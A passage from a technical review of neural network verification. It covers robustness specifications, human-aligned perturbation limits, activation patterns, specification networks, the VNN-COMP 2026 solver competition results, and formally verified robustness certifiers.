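Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. On the program's successful alterations at 0.4, a network trained without a defence gave the same label as people 51% of the time, while one built to resist such changes did so 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training. Networks trained on larger alterations matched people's labels less often, and the effect was already visible for changes below 0.1.

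These networks still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST's digits are centred and upright, and the dataset contains nothing like the altered images. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST image shows an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number, but it has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. A network that relies on such clues can be accurate and provably robust on MNIST while ignoring changes that matter to people.

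Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in their own network. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Adding 500 altered digits, labelled by ten people, to the training gave 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement. The labels had to come from people, because accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9% when Rauter and colleagues retrained the original network on labels that the program had assigned. These figures come from attacks on 100 images for each test, so they show a compromise in training and not a guarantee.

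Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose that, under some measure, every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Then one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image perfectly, by choosing the nearest example, so anyone who could construct that measure would already have a perfect classifier.

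### How much change people tolerate

That result may depend on the limit of 0.4, which is very large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a far smaller and more usual limit, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The study used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". Its best network set a record at the time by correctly classifying 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under a standard set of attacks. It misclassified altered versions of the other 2,629.

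Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 label these images. They counted an image as still fitting its label if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those cases, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the image now seemed to show an object of another class. Most of the others showed nothing recognisable.

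If a verifier proved some classifier correct and robust at all 10,000 test images for this ε, the classifier would have to give those 727 altered images labels that don't fit them. Verified robust accuracy above about 93% would therefore be partly a defect. The 93% figure is rough, since the raters were few and belonged to the research team. It could also be too high, since these attacks were designed to fool a network, and alterations designed to change what people see would probably invalidate more labels.

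An attack that fools a robust network is more likely to change the input's true label as well. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simple model in which one feature is strongly tied to the true label and many others only weakly. An attack can fool an ordinary classifier by changing the weak features, without changing the true label, but it has to change the strong feature to fool a robust classifier.

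If people decide when a label stops fitting, researchers can measure human limits before writing the specification. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* for eight kinds of degradation, including frost, blur, poor contrast and noise. About 2,000 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and said whether each showed a car. For each kind of degradation, five people labelled each of 1,000 original photographs and their degraded versions.

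Hu and colleagues measured changes to a photograph with an existing image-quality formula that follows human opinion fairly closely, rather than pixel by pixel. They used it to define a visual change score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the change is invisible or improves the picture. They then sorted the photographs by this score and looked for the point at which human accuracy dropped significantly below its level on the originals. For frost, this point was 0.84, so they require that frost up to that score must not lower a classifier's accuracy. A second requirement, which needs no true labels, is that the classifier's answers must stay as stable as people's do. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

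These limits allow much larger changes to an image than an ε-box does, and they have a justification that ε lacks. But limits measured on one collection of images do not apply to another. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are much less detailed, the limit for frost was 0.61. The limits are also averages, so a particular car may become invisible well before the limit is reached. A classifier that always answers "car" meets both requirements, since degradation changes neither its answers nor its accuracy.

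Hu and colleagues checked the requirements by sampling, not by proof. For the image classifier ResNet50, they drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within the human limit. Accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The test requires 95% confidence that accuracy does not drop, so ResNet50 failed, although the data are also compatible with no drop. Such a requirement would be difficult to turn into a proof obligation, because the quality formula depends on the statistics of the whole image and the set of photographs below a given visual change does not resemble the boxes that verifiers accept.

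### Regions that reach unseen images

Making ε smaller keeps the labels valid but can leave new images outside the verified regions. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs differed in some pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest ε in the MNIST problems of the 2021 verification competition. Boxes of that size around the training images therefore contained none of the test images. A verifier could prove every box safe without establishing anything about how the classifier handles newly written digits.

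Geng and colleagues replaced the box with a condition on the network's own units. An activation pattern lists some ReLUs that must be active and some that must be inactive, and the specification requires every input that follows the pattern to receive a certain label. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, if h2 is active and h1 is inactive, then A is positive and B is zero, so the label is A. This proof covers a triangle of inputs, including (0.05, 0.01) and (0.65, 0.01), which are 0.6 apart, while a box around (0.6, 0.2) could extend no further than 0.15.

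To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues ran the training images of that digit through the network. They listed a ReLU as active if it was active for at least a share δ of the images, and as inactive if it was inactive for at least that share. A lower δ puts more ReLUs on the list, so fewer images meet all the conditions. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

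| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 can receive another label. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, while the boxes cover none. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. With δ = 1.00, however, they could construct an input for any two patterns that follows both.

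Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate "machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST", which is too generous. A property with the precondition "the network's highest score is for 1" and the postcondition "the network outputs 1" holds for every network and covers every 1 that the network classifies correctly, but it is trivial. A pattern of hidden units is less trivial, but it also describes what happens inside the network and not what the image shows. The evidence that images following the pattern are 1s comes from the test results in the right-hand column of the table, not from the proof. Geng and colleagues show an image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1. They blame the label, and they may be right, but the proof doesn't establish whether the label is wrong.

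Patterns worked less well on photographs. Geng and colleagues found no usable pattern for CIFAR-10 at δ = 1.00, so they combined looser patterns with boxes. They tested seven images, each with a known counterexample at a distance smaller than ε = 0.12. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90, Marabou proved three of the seven safe, and it checked each image against only one wrong label. Adding the pattern helps because it excludes the counterexamples, so the proof does not cover them. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for patterns with as few ReLUs as possible, since removing conditions from a pattern lets it cover more inputs.

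### A second network as the definition

Boxes, human limits and activation patterns all leave out the statement that an image shows a stop sign. Xie and colleagues put it back by training another network to recognise stop signs and using its answer in the formula. They call it a specification network. If f drives the car and g looks for stop signs, the requirement is:

```
{ x1 = x2 }  y1 := f(x1); y2 := g(x2)  { if y2 = yes then y1 = decelerate }
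```

The solver searches for an image that, when given to both networks, makes g output "yes" and f output any action other than slowing down. The general form allows any number of networks.

The experiments used a simpler property, that f gives an image the label c whenever g detects class c. Xie and colleagues trained pairs of networks for ten kinds of German traffic sign and for the ten MNIST digits, and repeated each experiment five times. The networks were tiny; for the signs, f had three hidden layers of 12 ReLUs, g had three layers of 5, and the images measured 16 by 16 pixels. The property held for every pair of traffic-sign networks. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, in which it timed out.

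The successful proofs for traffic signs used the precondition "true", so they cover every possible input, including noise. Independently trained networks seldom agree to that extent, and Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the images explains it. But the property also holds trivially if g never answers "yes", so one has to know how often g recognises real signs to interpret such a proof.

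A second experiment restricted the inputs to plausible ones by using an autoencoder as g. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. The property required f to be confident about every image that g reproduces well. It failed for both datasets. On the digits, the counterexamples looked like digits, which makes them more useful for debugging than those found without the autoencoder, which were mostly noise. Xie and colleagues describe the property as correct classification with high confidence, but the formula does not include the true label, so a network that is confidently wrong also satisfies it.

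The specification network g is itself unverified. If g fails to detect faded stop signs, f may fail to detect them too, and the proof still succeeds. Xie and colleagues don't address this problem directly, but they advise developers to train g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that companies could publish specification networks for common use, and that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them as reference standards.

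This makes shared errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. The proof shows that f ignores a stop sign only if g missed it. If g finds 99% of the stop signs on some set of roads, f slows down for at least 99% of them. But the 99% figure comes from testing g, and a developer could get the same kind of estimate by testing f on the same photographs. The proof is useful when g has been tested far more than f could be, for instance because a whole industry uses g as its reference network. The proof doesn't limit false alarms, since f may also slow down where there is no sign.

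### Inputs made from a known scene

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid a second network by starting from the scene instead of the image. Their specification consists of a set of possible states of the world, a function that gives the true answer for each state, and a model of how a camera turns a state into an image. It covers exactly the images that the camera can produce from those states, and the right answer for each image is known because the state it came from is known.

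The example is a camera above a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera can sit up to 40 units to either side of the centre, where a unit is about 5 centimetres, and can turn up to 60 degrees either way. A network estimates the offset and the angle. It has two convolutional layers and a further layer of 100 neurons, and was trained on 130,000 generated images of 32 by 32 pixels.

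There are infinitely many states, so Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, divides them into small rectangles and treats each in four steps:

1. It reads the range of true answers from the rectangle itself, for example an offset between 10.0 and 10.1.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take while the camera moves within the rectangle. This gives a box of images.
3. A mixed-integer solver finds the range of the network's output on that box, say 9.8 to 10.4.
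4. It takes the largest possible difference between the two ranges as the error bound. Here that is the larger of 10.4 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.8, or 0.4.

Using 960,000 rectangles, each 0.1 units wide and 0.1 degrees high, the solver needed about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the error in the offset never exceeds 12.66 units, about 63 centimetres, and the error in the angle never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of the states, the bound on the offset error is 2.65 units, about 13 centimetres. Yang and Rinard also sampled images in every rectangle and found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees. The true maximum offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, and most of the bound comes from the network's actual errors rather than looseness in the method.

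This property is much closer to correctness than robustness is. A network that always reports a position at the centre of the road and a direction of straight ahead would be wrong by up to 40 units and 60 degrees, and the bounds would show it. Yang and Rinard also describe, but did not test, a version for classifiers, in which the network is provably correct on a rectangle if all the rectangle's states have the same true label and the lowest score for that label exceeds the highest score for every other label. A rectangle that straddles the boundary between two labels never gets a guarantee, however good the classifier is.

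This approach requires a simple world. Two quantities describe every state of this road, which has no traffic, shadows or rain. Adding a third, such as the height of the camera, divided into 100 steps, would multiply the number of rectangles by 100. Larger rectangles don't help much, because they leave more ReLUs undecided. Increasing the width beyond 0.2 increased the total solving time.

The guarantee also covers only images that the camera model can produce, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether a given image is one of them. But software can easily check whether the image falls into one of the boxes. If it does, the network's answer is provably accurate for some image in the same box, and its answer for the new image lies in the same narrow range. If it doesn't, the proof doesn't apply, and the software can raise a warning. The same check with ε-boxes around training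 images would be less useful, because nearly all good photographs fall outside those boxes.

### Regions of sentences

Both difficulties with the size of a region arise for text. A sentence classifier usually works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A verifier can draw a box around an embedding as it does around an image. Although every point near an image is also an image, almost no point near an embedded sentence corresponds to a sentence.

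Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two tasks in which a missed sentence could do harm. One classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that proposed laws would oblige a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other must recognise medical questions that call for caution. For each task, they measured the share of regions of the embedding space that a verifier could prove, and the share of new rewordings whose embeddings fell inside the proved regions. When the regions were ordinary boxes, small ones were easy to prove but contained hardly any sentences, and the proofs failed when the boxes were made large enough to contain more.

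They got better results by starting from sentences and altering each one, by introducing typing errors, deleting or repeating words, or having a language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box around the embeddings of all the versions and rotated it to fit more closely. The exact shape would be the convex hull, the tightest region without dents that contains all the points, but it takes far too long to compute when an embedding has many dimensions. The fitted boxes were easier to prove and contained more unseen rewordings than the ordinary ones. Part of the gain came from a better size, and the rest from the shape. Training the classifier on difficult points inside these boxes improved the results further.

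The sentences in a region did not always mean the same thing. In one original sentence, the user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?". The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the embedding of the rephrased sentence lies in a proved region, the classifier will certainly treat it as a question about being a machine. This is the same failure as with the altered digits, but it is harder to notice because nobody can turn an arbitrary point in the embedding space back into a sentence and read it, the way anyone can look at an image from the edge of a box.

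Casadio and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, the embedding error, which is how often sentences with the wrong meaning fall inside a proved region. To find such sentences, they had people judge the rewordings and also compared the wording and the embeddings automatically. Even a simple edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as inserting "no" before "pain when straightening knee" does, so they left negation out of the medical data.

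Casadio and colleagues describe an earlier method by Welbl and others for proving that a text classifier does not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. This property detects classifiers that respond too little to their input, whereas robustness requires the answer to stay the same under small changes. The property does not specify the correct label, and a classifier with the same confidence for every text satisfies it.

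In the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, the verifier analysed only the small classifier that reads the embeddings. It did not analyse the much larger network that computes them, Sentence-BERT or Sentence-GPT. The guarantee therefore applies to lists of numbers, and only running the embedding network can show whether a user's sentence produces numbers inside a proved region.

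## Solver competitions: which obligations are discharged

The annual competition VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the broadest public measurement of how many proof obligations verifiers can discharge in a few minutes. Thirteen tools entered in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. That figure depends heavily on which problems the competition includes.

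### How the competition works

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The person who proposes a benchmark chooses its time limits, which are supposed to total at most six hours. In 2026, a tool had 20 seconds for each instance about sentences and an average of 20 minutes for each instance about the largest image network.

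The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with fewer virtual processors and a graphics processor. Ten of the thirteen tools used a graphics processor.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has a better than 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and a tool with a negative total scores 0. As a result, a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080, and wrong answers on one benchmark can't reduce a tool's score on another.

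Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. If a tool reports a proof, the organisers accept its answer without seeing the proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an accepted "proof" is only an answer that no competitor refuted. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which the next section describes.

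Anyone can propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP, but only the teams that enter tools vote on them. Benchmarks with the support of at least half the voters form the regular track, which in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Another six benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed the extended track.

### What the tools had to prove

About two thirds of the regular instances concern local robustness, counting regions of any shape. In 975 instances, the region is a set of small pixel changes to an image. In 1,080, it is a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its rewordings, taken from the work of Casadio and colleagues described earlier. Another 172 concern images that a slight camera movement or a shearing distortion could produce. The 150 malware instances probably belong here too, but the organisers had not yet published a description of them.

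The rest are more varied. The collision-avoidance rules for ACAS Xu account for 186 instances. Another 194 concern networks inside computer systems, such as one that predicts where a database stores a record. These instances limit the prediction error or require monotonicity. Others concern the stability of a flying robot's controller, the wear of aircraft parts, and whether a network's plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's physical limits.

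The table shows a selection, with the number of instances that α,β-CROWN proved or refuted.

| Subject | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, large convolutional network (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Photographs, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 or 9,408 | 400 | 266 | 71 |
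| Road signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Camera movement indoors | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Malware | 0.1–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 |
| Sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Collision-avoidance rules | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Computer systems, error and monotonicity | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
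| Power grid limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Stability of a flying robot | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

The first two rows show why parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can do. α,β-CROWN proved all of the instances for the image network VGGNet16 but only 62% of those for the transformers, even though VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

Adding parameters means more multiplications, which a graphics processor does quickly, but each undecided ReLU can add cases to check. If only one pixel of a photograph can change, most ReLUs in a large network may stay active or stay inactive for every allowed input. The VGGNet16 instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of them in under 27 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three. The published description doesn't give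 the number of pixels that vary in each instance or the size of the changes, so the result doesn't establish how much disturbance a network of this size can provably withstand.

In the transformer benchmark, all 3,072 colour values of a small photograph can change at once, each by up to 1/255. A transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies input-dependent quantities together and uses the exponential function, so the constraints remain nonlinear even after the states of the ReLUs are fixed. The benchmark's proposers made the task easier by using only two or three layers and by replacing layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is simpler to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of the 200 instances. The two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

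Other benchmarks also combine a large network with few inputs. In one, a generator turns five numbers into an image of a road with a car ahead, and another network estimates the distance to the car. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances.

Problems that are hard in theory can be easy at the sizes used in the competition. One benchmark encodes 100 instances of the logic problem 3SAT as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Each instance has up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of its instances, while a newer tool, Bright, settled 68%.

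Tools have become much faster at checking the collision-avoidance networks. The original checks of the ten properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN took around two seconds on many of them.

### What the tools solved

The next table gives the results for the regular track. Each tool's share is out of all 3,373 instances, including those from benchmarks it did not attempt.

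| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 49.7% | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 |
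| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

The sentence benchmark strongly affects these totals. It supplies 32% of the instances and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, and its classifiers have only 128 ReLUs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9%.

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle, 205 concern the robustness of an image network to small pixel changes. The transformers account for 77, and most of the others involve residual networks, certifiably trained networks, or plain networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The best tool therefore ran out of time most often on local robustness of image classifiers, even though this is the most studied property in the field.

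Finding counterexamples is much easier than finding proofs. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the network's scores, then tries to prove the property with straight-line bounds, without ever branching. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On the two residual-network benchmarks it found 68 counterexamples and no proofs, partly because the proposers had removed the instances that simple bounds can prove. It settled 149 of the 150 instances in the malware benchmark, which suggests the benchmark no longer separates good tools from simple ones.

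Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe the tool as "vibe-coded", meaning they left most of the programming to the agent. Vibecheck combines known methods, including straight-line bounds, mixed-integer solving and branch-and-bound, with a GPU branching solver that its developers think may be new.

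Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the regular track. This is good evidence that its code has no common, obvious errors, since other tools had many chances to refute its 1,947 proofs. It doesn't establish that the tool is sound, because a bug that matters only when no competitor can find the counterexample would go unnoticed, however the code was written.

More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck, 38.9 of 65.4 points, came from the road-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 instances.

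### Wrong answers and disputed counterexamples

An incorrect answer can be a false proof, an invalid counterexample, or a claim that a counterexample exists without an input to support it. The published counts combine all three. Agate's 955 errors come largely from a late bug that corrupted the inputs it reported as counterexamples. The single error by α,β-CROWN was on an instance that no other tool settled, so it was probably a counterexample that failed the organisers' check.

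Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on sentences, where it earned 9,630 points but lost 12,900, and so scored 0. The other eight errors reduced its score to 0 on SoundnessBench (discussed in a later section), a set of instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples. If NeuralSAT had left those 94 instances unanswered, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

In 2026 the organisers changed the rules for checking counterexamples. Computers round numbers, so a tool and the organisers' software may calculate slightly different scores for the same input. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting inputs and outputs that missed the specification by no more than a small fixed tolerance. But a tolerance changes the problem, as the two-input network from the earlier sections shows.

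Suppose the specification requires label A for every input within 0.14999 of (0.6, 0.2). The smallest margin in this box is 0.3 − 2 × 0.14999 = 0.00002, so the property is true. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit (0.6, 0.35005) as a counterexample. This point lies just outside the box, and B wins there by 0.0001. Under the rules, a tool that proved the property and a tool that submitted this counterexample would both be right.

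Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and then compare the scores with the specification:

- If the scores satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong.
- If the scores miss it by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof.
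- If the scores miss it by more, the answer is incorrect.

In the example, the organisers would now reject (0.6, 0.35005). The point (0.6, 0.34999) lies on the edge of the box, and they would still give points for it because A leads there by only 0.00002.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, as happened in the extended track on a benchmark of 50 instances about a car's cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample on at least one instance, and they penalised nobody. The tools and the organisers' software get different last digits in a calculation here, which is a small example of the gap between proofs about real numbers and running code.

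Some answers credited as proofs were not proofs. SobolBox only samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs, and it may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but it received credit for 204 "proofs", including 115 on the collision-avoidance networks. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only a probability that the property holds.

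ACT's result on the transformers is harder to interpret. It reported proofs for all 200 instances, typically in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 with up to 100 seconds each. ACT was much weaker on most other image benchmarks, and seven of its ten errors were on distorted digits. The organisers give no explanation. The proposers had removed every instance for which they could find a counterexample, so all 200 answers may be correct, but the benchmark is also unlikely to expose a false proof, as the proposers warn. The result needs an independent check before it can count as a breakthrough in verifying transformers.

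### Networks trained to be provable

A developer can also make proofs easier by training the network differently. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training also lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole box around each example. Developers usually compute this bound with interval arithmetic, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

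Training on this bound alone costs much accuracy, so current methods mix it with adversarial training. The method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, MTL-IBP, uses a weight w between 0 and 1:

```
loss = (1 − w) · (loss at the worst input an attack finds)
       + w · (upper bound on the loss over the whole box)
```

A larger w makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Kaulen trained six networks this way, four on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The proved column below gives the verified robust accuracy, often called "certified accuracy". The last column adds the unresolved images, because the network might be robust on all of them.

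| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Unresolved | Proved at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
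| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

Making the standard network robust to larger changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 reduces that accuracy by 26 percentage points, to below 60%.

The unresolved images also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved share than the standard one, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%, so these figures don't establish which network is more robust. Overall, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 5%. Kaulen concludes that verification has become a bottleneck for this kind of training, because better training is of little use if nobody can prove that it worked.

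At 8/255 the verifier leaves few images unresolved, so the low figures are due to the networks, not the verifier. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested at the same ε resisted attacks on 73.71% of images, about twice the share proved robust here. That figure is only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might succeed on more images. Still, the comparison suggests that training for provability loses some robustness as well as accuracy.

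Kaulen built a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks, deliberately favouring difficult ones. For each network he chose two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100, three that took up to 1,000, and three that it had failed to settle. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leading tools, but produced no proofs.

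### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the results

The competition's success rates are measured on selected instances rather than ordinary inputs. For the residual networks and the transformers, the proposers removed images whose robustness a simple bounding method could already prove. They also removed transformer instances with known counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's 62% on the transformers is therefore a success rate on hard instances, and the networks' verified robust accuracy could be higher or lower. Selection can also favour easy problems, since the teams that vote have little reason to support a benchmark that their tools can't read.

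The α,β-CROWN team helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which might have given its tool an advantage. This doesn't explain its win over Vibecheck, which scored slightly more on those seven, 646 points to 644. It may have contributed more to α,β-CROWN's lead over weaker tools. On one of the seven, about the stability of a flying robot, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 instances, and no other tool settled more than nine.

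Developers also tune their tools to the benchmarks, many of which return every year. The NNV team, for example, chooses a different strategy for each benchmark, whereas the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. In the previous competition, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This prevents teams from tuning their tools to individual instances, but they can still tune them to a familiar network. An engineer with a new network and no expert help may get results closer to SuperSimple's than to α,β-CROWN's.

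The totals don't measure how much the field improved in a year either. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and its regular track had a different set of problems. α,β-CROWN won both times under the same scoring of 10 and −150 points, but the way of checking counterexamples also changed. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to track progress.

All the tools take the specifications as given. The 418 proofs about sentences cover boxes of embeddings, some of which may contain rewordings with a different meaning, as Casadio and colleagues found. The indoor camera benchmark has a realistic purpose, recognising objects from a moving robot, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the movements it covers are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

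## Machine-checked proofs of classifiers and of the tools that certify them

VNN-COMP exposes a false proof only if a competing tool happens to find a counterexample. It is more reliable to prove that the tool itself is sound, or to check each of its answers with a small program that has been proved correct. Both are deductive verification in the narrow sense, applied to ordinary code that people wrote. Such code can contain loops, so the proofs need invariants. But the specification, "the program never certifies an output that isn't robust", translates directly into logic, whereas nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a 7".

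### From layer norms to a certified distance

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier in Dafny and proved it sound. It uses a Lipschitz bound for each margin, as the abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues do, so it never searches through ReLU cases.

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A layer multiplies its input v by a matrix M of weights and then applies the ReLUs. The operator norm ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector, so for any two inputs v and u:

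```
|Mv − Mu| = |M(v − u)| ≤ ‖M‖ · |v − u|
```

A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the same limit holds after the ReLUs. Each further layer multiplies the limit by its own norm. In the last layer, the margin between labels j and i depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, and the norm of a single row is at most its Euclidean length. This gives a bound for each pair of labels in a network with n layers:

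```
L(j,i) = ‖M1‖ · ‖M2‖ · ... · ‖M(n−1)‖ · |row j of Mn − row i of Mn|
```

If the input moves by at most ε, the margin can shrink by at most ε·L(j,i). The label j is therefore robust if its margin over every other label i exceeds ε·L(j,i).

For the two-input network from the earlier sections, the calculation is short.

```
first layer:    rows (1, 1) and (1, −1)            norm √2
last layer:     row of A − row of B = (−1, 1)      length √2
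margin bound:   √2 · √2 = 2
```

The margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.3, so the certifier can guarantee label A for any ε below 0.15, which is again the true limit. In deeper networks the product is usually too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

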